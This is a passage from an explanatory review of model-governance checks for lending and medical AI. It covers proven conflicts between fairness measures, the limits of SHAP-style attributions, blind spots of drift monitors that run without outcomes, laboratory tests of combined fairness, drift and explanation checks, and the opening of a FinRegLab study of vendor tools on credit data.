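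Missing protected attributes are a more immediate obstacle. Without a record of customers' sex, the software cannot separate women's rows from men's, and the fairness columns stay empty while the drift and explanation charts look normal. Even with the data, the monitor covers only the groups that someone has defined. Ghosh and colleagues require the developer to list these groups before release, along with the inputs that identify them and the alert thresholds. If the bank lists men and women but not women over 60, a fall in approvals for older women will show up only through its effect on the average for all women.

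## What can be proved about the checks, alone and together

A bank can fix some weaknesses in these checks by collecting more data or choosing better thresholds, but others are mathematical and would remain even if the software had no faults. Researchers have proved such limits for fairness measures, feature attributions and monitoring without outcomes. A bank can use simple arithmetic to work out how much it gains by running several checks at once.

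### Fairness measures that conflict

Suppose the bank builds a second model, which flags borrowers who are likely to miss payments so that the bank can cut their credit limits. Groups A and B have 1,000 borrowers each, of whom 500 in A and 250 in B will miss payments, so the base rates are 0.5 and 0.25. In each group, the model flags 80% of the borrowers who will miss payments, and 70% of its flags are correct. Both groups have a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), of 0.7.

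In group A, the model correctly flags 400 late payers. They make up 70% of its flags, so it also flags about 171 borrowers who would have paid on time, or 34% of the 500 reliable borrowers. In group B, it correctly flags 200 late payers and wrongly flags about 86 borrowers, or 11% of the 750 reliable ones. A reliable borrower in group A is three times as likely to lose credit, even though the model is equally precise in both groups and finds the same share of late payers.

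The same steps work for any numbers. In a group of *n* people with base rate *p*, the model makes TPR × *p* × *n* correct flags, and for each of them it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *n* reliable people gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives.

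*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this relation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the maker, answered that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates were the same for both groups, the formula would give black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times as high. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who did reoffend, which widened the gap.

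Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who score 0.3, 30% turn out to have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
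- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Calibration and balance conflict when groups have different base rates, unless prediction is perfect. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If people with the outcome have an average score of *x* and people without it have an average score of *y*, then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, so *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). Balance requires the same *x* and *y* in both groups. When the base rates differ, both groups can satisfy this equation only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. The result holds for any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

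However, the theorem does not explain the 20-point gap in true positive rates in the bank's lending model, because the base rates in the test data are equal: 70% of men and 70% of women repaid.

One reply is that approximate equality is enough. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of precision, false positive rate and false negative rate that keep two groups within a chosen tolerance of each other. On their grid of possible values, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

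They also searched real datasets for selections of people that approximately satisfied all three measures. In loan data from Taiwan, where the base rates were 21% for women and 24% for men, the search found one for every number of people to be selected. In Ukrainian results for a German exam, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in urban ones, it found none. Because the search used the true outcomes, it can show that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find one from the inputs.

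A tolerance set in percentage points can also allow one group's error rate to be several times the other's. If the collections model had a precision of 0.9 and a true positive rate of 0.5, its false positive rates would be 5.6% for group A and 1.9% for the other group. These rates differ by less than five points, but reliable borrowers in group A would be three times as likely to lose credit as those in the other group.

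Another response is to choose one measure and justify it. If flagged people get help, such as extra tutoring, the main harm is to those the model misses, so Bell and colleagues suggest comparing false negative rates. If flagged people face a penalty, false positives matter more. Amsterdam had to weigh such trade-offs in a model for screening welfare applications. The choice is ethical, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness itself is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

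The theorem implies that a toolkit's deployment gate requiring exact equality on precision and both error rates would block every imperfect model whenever base rates differ. A model can also pass on one measure and fail on another, as the lending model does. An auditor who hears that a model "passed its fairness checks" therefore learns little unless the bank also explains which measure and tolerance it chose, and why.

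### What an attribution leaves open

A rejected applicant who sees that income had a positive attribution may conclude that more income would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unreliable for a large class of methods and models.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties. The theorem also requires that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood of the applicant that the user is asking about, and that the models under consideration be highly flexible, as neural networks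 of reasonable size can be. Under these conditions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the applicant.

Even when a model has only one input, an attribution can't establish whether increasing that input would raise or lower the score. Suppose a model scores applicants by their number of credit accounts, and the background applicants are evenly divided among two, three and four accounts. One version of the model gives them scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.60, and another gives them 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10. Both versions average 0.40, so an applicant with three accounts, who scores 0.50, gets an attribution of +0.10 from either. Opening a fourth account would raise her score to 0.60 in the first version and lower it to 0.10 in the second.

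Even if a postcode gets an attribution of zero, the bank cannot conclude that the model ignores postcodes, because a different postcode might still change the score. Guessing from the attribution alone whether the model responds to an input is not guaranteed to be more accurate than a coin toss. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often such guesses fail for models that people actually train.

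Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and computed attributions for 20 test cases per network. They used the attributions to predict the effect of raising or lowering an input, and to predict whether the model was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, as did plain gradients, which measure the slope of the model's output at the record being explained, but both also failed in many cases.

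The result has several exceptions. If the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour exactly, so the theorem is of little concern to a bank with a simple points-based scorecard. Gradients are reliable for very small changes. Another exception is a model restricted so that the score never falls as income rises, although the bank then knows the direction of income's effect without any attribution.

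The most general solution is to run the model again with different inputs. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, a test of whether any of ten inputs matters needs about 20,000 runs to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time. That is a worst case, and a lender checking the effect of one applicant's income can try a few dozen incomes. The counterfactuals in Microsoft's dashboard are also based on rerunning the model with different inputs.

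*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a formal version in the proof checker Lean, that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs carry almost the same information and equally accurate models rely mainly on different ones. Suppose income and credit limit are two such inputs, and a bank replaces a model that relies mainly on one with a model that relies mainly on the other. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them, and declaring a tie leaves the ranking incomplete. A release gate that compares a new model's attributions with the old model's could therefore fail after a retraining that changed nothing important.

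Researchers disagree about how far SHAP itself is at fault. *The Attribution Impossibility* says that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values and that the limit comes from explaining a single model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models whose exact SHAP scores are misleading, and argues that the software's approximations make the problem worse. Both positions are compatible with using SHAP to divide up the difference between one score and an average. Problems arise when someone treats that division as advice to an applicant or as proof that the model ignores an input.

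### Changes that monitors without outcomes miss

The limit on monitoring follows from three steps:

1. If the model and the background data are fixed, an applicant's score, decision and attributions depend only on her inputs. A group's selection rate depends on those decisions and on who belongs to the group.
2. The mix of inputs and groups can stay the same while the outcomes change.
3. When that happens, every statistic calculated without outcomes behaves as it did before, because nothing that goes into it has changed.

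Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to the bank in each of two successive periods, and between the two periods a large employer of women cuts its staff's hours. The women in the second period state the same incomes and debts as those in the first, but more of them later default.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PSI for every input | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity of attribution ranking (NDCG) | 1 | 1 |
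| Men approved | 360 of 600 | 360 of 600 |
| Women approved | 180 of 400 | 180 of 400 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Approved men who default | 24 (7%) | 24 (7%) |
| Approved women who default | 12 (7%) | 54 (30%) |

The rows that can be calculated without outcomes are the same before and after the change. Real figures would also vary by chance from month to month, but the change would not increase that variation. After the change, the bank lends to 42 more women who cannot repay, which loses the bank money and damages the women's credit records.

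Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran this test on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. A model trained on loans from 2008 scored loans from the following ten years while four monitors tracked its inputs and scores. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans changed none of the monitors' readings. As Solozobov acknowledges, this result was certain in advance because the monitors never used the outcomes.

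The more informative result is that all four monitors were above their alarm thresholds from 2012 onwards even with no artificial drift added, because the borrowers changed so much over the decade. A bank would normally retrain its model more than once in ten years, so this is a stress test. Still, it shows that the alarms could sound continuously without indicating whether repayment had become harder to predict.

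In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary model's new accuracy without assumptions that specify how inputs relate to outcomes. One such assumption is that the relation has not changed. Another is that only the proportion of people with each outcome has changed, and the people with each outcome look the same as before. The same new inputs can fit both assumptions but imply a different accuracy under each, so the data cannot be used to choose between them.

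A monitor that reduces each case to one number can also miss changes in the inputs. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, studied tests that score how unusual each new case is and accumulate evidence of a change. The test did not detect a switch from images of digits to images of handwritten letters selected to have the same distribution of scores. Similarly, a bank that monitors only its model's scores could miss a shift from applicants with low incomes and low debts to those with high incomes and high debts.

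Some newer monitors try to detect falling accuracy without outcomes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, generate many alternative versions of a model and record how often they disagree with it on familiar cases. The monitor raises an alarm if they disagree unusually often on new cases, which helps to separate harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. But the proof that the alarm tracks real errors assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same, so it does not cover the bank's problem. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) instead trains a second model to predict the first one's errors, but acknowledges that without outcomes it is hard to confirm that the alarm still works after a shift.

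A more practical reply is that outcomes rarely change alone. A rise in interest rates, for example, also affects who applies for a loan and how much they ask for. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), drift detectors that use no outcomes rely on the assumption that the two kinds of change often happen together. That may be a good assumption for some lenders, but the proof does not show how often it fails. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and how weak depends on the business.

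The remedy is to collect some outcomes. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are needed for models that may return several possible answers when unsure. The goal is for the returned answers to include the true one at a chosen rate for every type of case, including rare ones. With two possible outcomes, a target rate of 90% and 95% confidence, their formula requires 42 new cases of each outcome before the audit can set any useful threshold. Halving the permitted error in the threshold roughly quadruples the number of cases. These numbers are modest for a large lender, but the cases must come from the current population, whose outcomes arrive late.

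### Combining checks that share data

The checks in an integrated toolkit all use the same table, so combining them adds no information beyond what the table contains. An engineer who runs the same checks separately gets the same numbers. If the integrated version catches more harms, the gain has to come from what people notice in the results and what they do next.

The value of running several checks instead of one depends on whether they miss the same harms. The table below illustrates this with invented figures, in which each check catches 60% of all harms. The middle column assumes that the checks fail independently. The last column assumes that every check misses the same 30% of harms and that the checks fail independently on the rest.

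| Checks | Caught if failures are independent | Caught if 30% of harms are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 60% |
| Two | 84% | 68.6% |
| Three | 93.6% | 69.8% |

In the last column the third check adds about one percentage point, and no number of similar checks could take the total above 70%. No one knows what share of harms is invisible in a real system, but such harms can arise in several ways. The outcome column may record the wrong thing, as when a health programme uses the cost of care in place of the need for it. The people harmed may be missing from the table because the bank's advertising never reached them, or the outcomes may have changed since the data were recorded.

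*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a case in which a second check did not help. The task was to detect when two probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, agree on a wrong answer. The better probe's confidence detected these errors slightly better than the two probes' combined confidence. A detector trained on labelled examples from related datasets also did worse than a confidence score that used no labels, at 0.657 against 0.773 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study concludes that labels help only when they come from the data the system is working on.

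False alarms accumulate as well. Suppose a monitor runs 50 independent tests a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that no test gives a false alarm is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The bank would therefore get at least one alert in about 92% of the months in which nothing had changed.

The bank could cut that figure to about 5% by allowing each test only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but each test would then miss more real changes. Or it could act only when at least two of three checks raise an alert. If the checks are independent and each catches 60% of harms, that rule catches 64.8% of them, compared with 93.6% when the bank acts on any single alert.

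However, tests that share data are not independent. One odd batch of applications can set off the input, score and attribution monitors together. False alarms therefore occur in fewer months than the calculation suggests, but each of those months brings several alerts. Staff may mistake these for separate confirmations of a problem, though all come from the same batch.

A check with its own source of information raises the share of harms caught and helps staff tell real alarms from false ones. In the illustration, a fourth check on the same table would raise that share from 69.8% to just under 70%, while an audit that independently caught 60% of harms, including those invisible to the other checks, would raise it to about 88%. Solozobov recommends periodic audits with true outcomes for this reason. For the lending model, the bank could approve a small random share of the applicants whom the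 model would refuse. Some of them would default, at a cost to the bank and to themselves, but after a year or two the bank could estimate how many refused women would have repaid.

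## Laboratory tests of combined checks

In a laboratory, researchers can plant a known flaw in a model or its data and see which checks find it. The ideal test of an integrated toolkit would give one group of staff the combined checks and another group the same checks in separate windows, then count the flaws each group found. No published test of a full toolkit appears to have done this, even in 2025 or 2026. The closest are a test of commercial tools on credit data and a combined pipeline for heart disease. Otherwise, researchers have tested the checks in pairs. Most of those experiments date from 2022 to 2024, so their results reflect the models and software of that time.

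### Flaws that nobody suspects

The LIME paper helped popularise explanations by showing that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A bank would want explanations to reveal similar flaws in its lending model, ideally before anyone suspects a problem.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can provide assurance. They trained image classifiers with planted flaws. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so that a model for estimating bone age learned to rely on the tag. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the tag, pattern or blur to other images switched its answer to the associated category more than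 85% of the time.

The researchers then compared each explanation with the correct one, which would highlight only the planted mark. They rated visual similarity on a scale where unrelated pictures score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For the tagged hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so a user who already suspected the tag could confirm that the model relied on it. But the same methods highlighted the tag when they explained a sound model that ignored it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to a user who was looking for it.

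Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible flaws. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
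|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the flawed model. Even without a warning, though, two of the three kinds of explanation lowered the flawed model's median rating by a point and left the sound model's unchanged. A rating of 3 still expresses only doubt, and a team that doubts a model may release it anyway.

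The study covered only image models and did not test SHAP or LIME. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) countered that some explanations may reveal unsuspected flaws, and proposed a way to compare different kinds of explanation on that task. Similar caution is warranted for tabular data, because SHAP predicted a model's behaviour little better than chance in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

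These results give some support for combining explanations with fairness checks, because a gap in approval rates can serve as a warning. But a bank learns from the gap only which group to look at, while the warned participants knew which marks might be causing problems. The experiment does not show whether a warning that identifies only the group would be enough.

### Methods that disagree

A bank that looks for the cause of a gap may get different answers from different explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

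Krishna and colleagues developed measures for these concerns. Suppose LIME lists income, debt and age as the top three reasons for a refusal, while SHAP lists debt, income and length of employment. Two of the three inputs appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.67. No input has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.

The researchers applied such measures to six explanation methods and four datasets. One dataset contained 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, with seven inputs each. Feature agreement among the top five inputs was relatively high on this dataset, but it could not have fallen below 0.6, because any two lists of five drawn from seven inputs share at least three. Comparing how the methods ordered the inputs was more informative. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants,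 meaning that one method tended to rank low the inputs that the other ranked high. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which had 20 inputs. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

In a separate exercise, 25 researchers and data scientists compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and judged in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna and colleagues had chosen the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so this figure does not measure how often methods disagree in practice. More tellingly, in 86% of responses participants then either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

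Some disagreement between LIME and SHAP is legitimate because they measure different things. It becomes a problem when a team treats both as answers to the same question. One interviewee had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal. The interviewee thought the first explanation made the prediction trustworthy and the second did not. That team's choice of explanation method could therefore determine whether the model passed.

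*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), written partly at the monitoring company Arthur, proposes training models so that different explanation methods give more similar results. This would give a bank more consistent reasons, but not necessarily more useful ones. Two methods could both rank postcode as the most important factor without revealing that it was a proxy for ethnicity.

### What explanations add to a fairness check

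Baker and Xiang (2023) reviewed the literature in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* and concluded that explainability is the foundation of every part of responsible AI, including fairness.

In one of their examples, models predicted whether young offenders would reoffend. LIME showed that the models relied largely on fixed facts, such as sex and nationality, when these were available. The researchers also trained models with and without these facts, and found that including them made the models more likely to wrongly label men and foreigners as future reoffenders. LIME pointed to a cause of this gap, and comparing the models tested it. But even without LIME, the fairness measures would have revealed the gap, and the researchers could have tried removing the fixed facts.

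Another system, Gopher, explains the gap itself by removing subsets of the training data and measuring the effect on fairness, which identifies the kinds of record responsible. A third is a prototype for loan decisions in which people without technical training mark decisions as fair or unfair and suggest different weights for the inputs. Adopting their suggestions made approval rates more equal, though users can also introduce their own biases. These prototypes show that combining explanations with fairness checks can be useful, but as Baker and Xiang describe them, none was used to measure how much the explanations added.

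Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined the same belief more sceptically. They collected 175 articles, starting from a search in September 2022, and sorted the claims in them into seven types. Some articles claimed that explanations help people report unfairness, trace its source or reduce it, while others claimed that explanations make people feel decisions are fair. Deck and colleagues found the literature highly optimistic but often vague about which explanation would help whom, and how.

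Deck and colleagues point out that a bank can measure unequal approval rates without explaining a single decision. Explanations may also encourage the wrong remedy. If an explanation attributes much of a model's output to sex and the bank trains a new model to ignore sex, the new model can still treat women worse through other inputs. Perceived fairness is an even weaker guide. In one study they cite, it fell when explanations helped people see that results were biased. The explanations had worked, but a toolkit judged by user satisfaction would have scored worse because of them.

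Deck and colleagues also cite the warning that a dishonest company can present clean-looking explanations while its model discriminates.

AI policy documents still often link explanations to fairness. Of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability, 26 also discuss fairness, according to *Beyond XAI* (2023). But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) holds that methods that explain a finished model from its inputs and outputs alone cannot reliably certify its fairness. It argues that researchers should study the fairness of explanations separately, because explanations can themselves be biased. On this view, a toolkit that adds explanations also needs to check them for bias.

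### Attributions as a drift monitor

Pairing explanations with drift monitoring has been more clearly successful. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that trains a simple classifier to distinguish familiar cases from new ones by their SHAP values. If the classifier does no better than chance, the monitored model is using its inputs as before. If it does better, the classifier's coefficients show which inputs account for the change.

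The researchers tested attributions on three artificial changes, with 50,000 cases before and after each. The table shows which kinds of monitoring would detect each change.

| Change in the data | Each input separately | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated inputs become correlated | No | Yes | Yes |
| An input unrelated to the outcome shifts | Yes | No | No |
| Two inputs exchange their ranges | Yes | No | Yes |

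In the first case, the correlation between the two inputs rose from 0 to 0.2 while each input's distribution stayed the same. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the individual inputs detected no significant change, with *p*-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The same tests on the SHAP values gave *p*-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A joint test on both inputs also detects such a change, so attributions are not necessary to find it.

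The other two cases are more important for integration. In the last one, a model adds two numbers, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. After the ranges are swapped, the sums have the same distribution as before, but each number contributes a different amount. Separate monitors for inputs and predictions would therefore show changed inputs and unchanged predictions in both the second and third rows. Only the attributions distinguish a change that the model ignores from one that alters how it reaches its answers, so here the joined check gives an engineer information that the two separate monitors do not.

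Amazon's monitor would lose this advantage because it uses only the ranking of the inputs. In the third case, the two numbers have equally large attributions in training, so the monitor's score would stay at 1 even though the average size of each attribution quadrupled.

None of the three changes shows that a model has become less accurate. In the last case, the sums are still correct. Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot detect concept drift or predict a loss of accuracy.

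They also tried the detector on American census data. They trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to people across the country in 2018. California itself had changed least, while Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of citizenship status. This result is plausible and gives an engineer a useful lead, but it does not show whether the model's predictions were worse in Puerto Rico. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) develops the same approach and adds LIME as a source of attributions.

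Nirujan and colleagues' review describes a later phishing-detection system that combines three statistical drift measures with changes in SHAP values. Its makers reported that it detected drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. This result shows that a combined monitor can be fast enough for live use, but it does not show that the SHAP values caught anything the other measures missed.

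### Fairness, drift and explanation in one monitor

FairCanary comes closest to combining all three checks. It compares the scores of two groups at matching ranks and uses stored attributions to explain the difference. Ghosh and colleagues tested it on a formula that predicted job seekers' starting salaries from their location, education, experience and type of engineering work, but not their sex. They generated 20,000 imaginary applicants a day for three days, half of them women. On the second day they simulated a data error that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree, which cut her predicted salary by $20,000.

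On the first day, women's average prediction was $156 higher than men's. On the second day, it was $8,677 lower. Education accounted for most of the difference in the attributions. From these results, an engineer would know that something had gone wrong, whom it affected and which column to inspect.

Ghosh and colleagues compared this with two ordinary fairness measures, using three salaries as cut-offs. They flagged a result if the difference reached 20 percentage points or the ratio fell below 0.80.

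| Predicted salary above | Difference in rates on day two (points) | Ratio of women's rate to men's | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.6 | 0.99 | None |
| $100,000 | 8.3 | 0.85 | None |
| $200,000 | 1.0 | 0.66 | Ratio only |

These figures imply that about 54% of men and 45% of women had predictions above $100,000, but neither measure flagged this difference. The ratio failed only at $200,000, a level that predictions reached for about 3% of men and 2% of women.

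The comparison favours FairCanary partly because of the chosen thresholds. A limit of five points would have caught the problem at $100,000, as would a comparison with the previous day, when the gap there was less than one point. Ghosh and colleagues set no threshold for their own measure in this test, so the test does not establish how often FairCanary would raise false alarms.

An ordinary drift monitor might have found the error, depending on how many applicants had postgraduate degrees. If the share was 20%, as the paper reports, the error would have halved it, and the population stability index for education would have been about 0.08, below the usual level for action. But an error affecting 20% of women should have lowered their average prediction by $4,000, less than half of the reported drop. The reported drop implies a share of about 44%, which would have given an index of about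 0.23, enough to prompt an investigation. Even then, the index would not have shown that only women were affected. Splitting the data by group adds that information, and the attributions add the likely cause.

Reusing stored attributions also saves computing time. An earlier method calculated new Shapley values for every pair of groups it compared, whereas FairCanary's extra work grows only in proportion to the number of people and inputs. Ghosh and colleagues describe FairCanary's approach as an order of magnitude faster.

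They recommend using their measure alongside those that need true outcomes, because a difference in scores only approximates discrimination. The test was also limited to one error planted in a known formula. It shows that the three checks can work together on a fault that suits them, which is more than most of this literature offers, but it did not require anyone to find a fault they didn't already know was there.

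### Drift alarms without a fall in accuracy

A drift alarm is useful only if someone can tell what it means. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada, before and after COVID-19 arrived. They tracked the accuracy of a model for detecting 14 conditions and ran one drift monitor on the images, another on the model's outputs, and a third on both.

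The combined monitor detected the start of the pandemic and the end of its first wave, with a delay, while the model's overall accuracy stayed roughly the same. Kore and colleagues therefore argue that hospitals should monitor both patient data and accuracy, because accuracy can remain stable even when the patients change in a major way.

Part of the mismatch comes from using averages. In an artificial test that changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall measures moved by less than three percentage points, but results for individual conditions were more sensitive. A hospital that monitored only the average could miss a decline in detecting one disease. In other cases, the patients may have changed without any effect on accuracy, so the alarm is correct about the data but is not evidence of harm.

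The experiments also tested whether monitoring both images and outputs detects drift better than monitoring either alone. The combination usually worked better than monitoring images alone, but monitoring outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as the combination.

Sensitivity depended heavily on which group of patients increased. With samples of 4,000 images, the combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they increased the proportion of men, samples of 500 never produced a significant result, and samples of 4,000 did so only after a 40% increase. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

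A newer experiment separates a change in the data from harm more precisely. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered two public chest X-ray models' internal representation of each image in directions that the final layer ignores. The outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor on the internal representation raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. Both results were correct, since the representation had changed and the predictions had not.

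The researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as adding noise or reducing contrast. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, to test which signals could predict harm. The change in the average predicted probability predicted harm best. Signals from the internal representation did no better than assuming that every alteration caused the average amount of harm.

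But the ranking depended on the definition of harm. For two other measures of accuracy, a representation signal ranked first. Both models had also failed the minimum accuracy the researchers had set in advance, so the results provide little evidence about hospitals. The lesson for toolkits is that putting more alarms on the same screen does not show users which ones matter.

One remedy is to test the monitor on the intended model before release. Nirujan and colleagues describe Augur, a framework that introduces artificial drift during development and records which drift measures track the loss of accuracy. One measure indicated change early, while another accumulated evidence more steadily. A bank could use such a test to choose the measure that suits its model, but only for the kinds of drift it simulated.

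### From prototypes to working systems

Much of this research stays in the laboratory, according to the November 2026 review by Nirujan and colleagues. They found 2,590 records in six databases and added papers from citations and recent conferences. Many of the 44 studies that met their criteria propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic production settings, over long periods, or as part of an organisation's ordinary decisions.

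The studies focus more on accountability, audits and compliance than on human oversight. Many acknowledge that a person should review the results, but fewer specify who is responsible or how that person's decision should change the system. This helps explain why the reviewers rarely found the continuous loop mentioned earlier. Data platforms, model-serving software and governance tools often each monitor only their own part of the process, so an engineer who receives an alert may not know whether a data feed has broken, an input is out of date or the population has changed. This uncertainty also contributes to alert fatigue.

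Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, is an exception. It monitors medical imaging models at several healthcare facilities by using a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and comparing them with the imaging models' predictions. Staff can investigate disagreements and feed the results back into the monitoring. The language model needs checking as well, because the comparison depends on it reading the reports correctly. The review describes Assess-AI as a way to monitor performance, not as a combination of fairness checks and explanations.

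Ordinary software projects are further from combining these checks in one system. One study in the review examined 53,925 open-source projects and found that developers adopted simple tools for recording experiments far more often than drift monitors. Another looked at 85 projects that used libraries such as Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and SHAP. Their developers mostly logged training results and system performance, and rarely kept fairness measures, subgroup results or explanations. Without those records, a team cannot later check whether a gap between groups opened when the drift alarm went off.

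## A test of seven vendors' tools on credit models

The fullest public test of commercial tools used American credit data. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, and researchers at Stanford's business school gave the same lending models to seven companies and compared the companies' results with those from open-source tools. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) reported the findings in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a July 2023 update of a study first published in 2022. The versions they tested are now more than three years old, and the vendors have probably changed the tools since.

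Two of the companies, Arthur and Fiddler, sell the monitoring platforms described earlier. H2O.ai sells software that builds models automatically, SolasAI specialises in reducing discrimination, Stratyfy and Zest AI serve lenders, and RelationalAI sells a data platform. The researchers set each task separately, so they tested the methods inside these products, not whole dashboards. They hid which company produced which result and changed the code names from task to task, so a bank cannot use the study to choose a vendor.

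The companies could skip tasks, and some attempted tasks that their products did not normally cover. The companies' own specialists ran the tools, so the results show what expert users could achieve, and a lender's staff might do worse.

JPMorgan Chase, the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth and Flourish Ventures, an investment firm, funded the study. JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard could gain from wider use of machine learning in lending, which is a reason to read the favourable findings closely. The study also reports that some tools did no better than choosing inputs at random.

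### The data and the models

The researchers used credit reports from one of the three national credit bureaus for more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models had to predict whether an applicant would fall seriously behind on a card, go bankrupt or have a card debt written off within two years. About 15% of the people with a known outcome did. The outcome was missing for roughly 250,000 others, mainly because lenders had rejected their applications.

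Credit reports do not record race, so the researchers estimated it from surnames and addresses. They then compared Black and Hispanic applicants, combined into one minority group, with non-Hispanic white applicants. The bureau required them to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, which made it harder for the specialists to use their knowledge of lending.

The researchers built four models, two with 44 inputs and two with all 652. XGBoost, the most accurate, adds together the results of many small decision trees.

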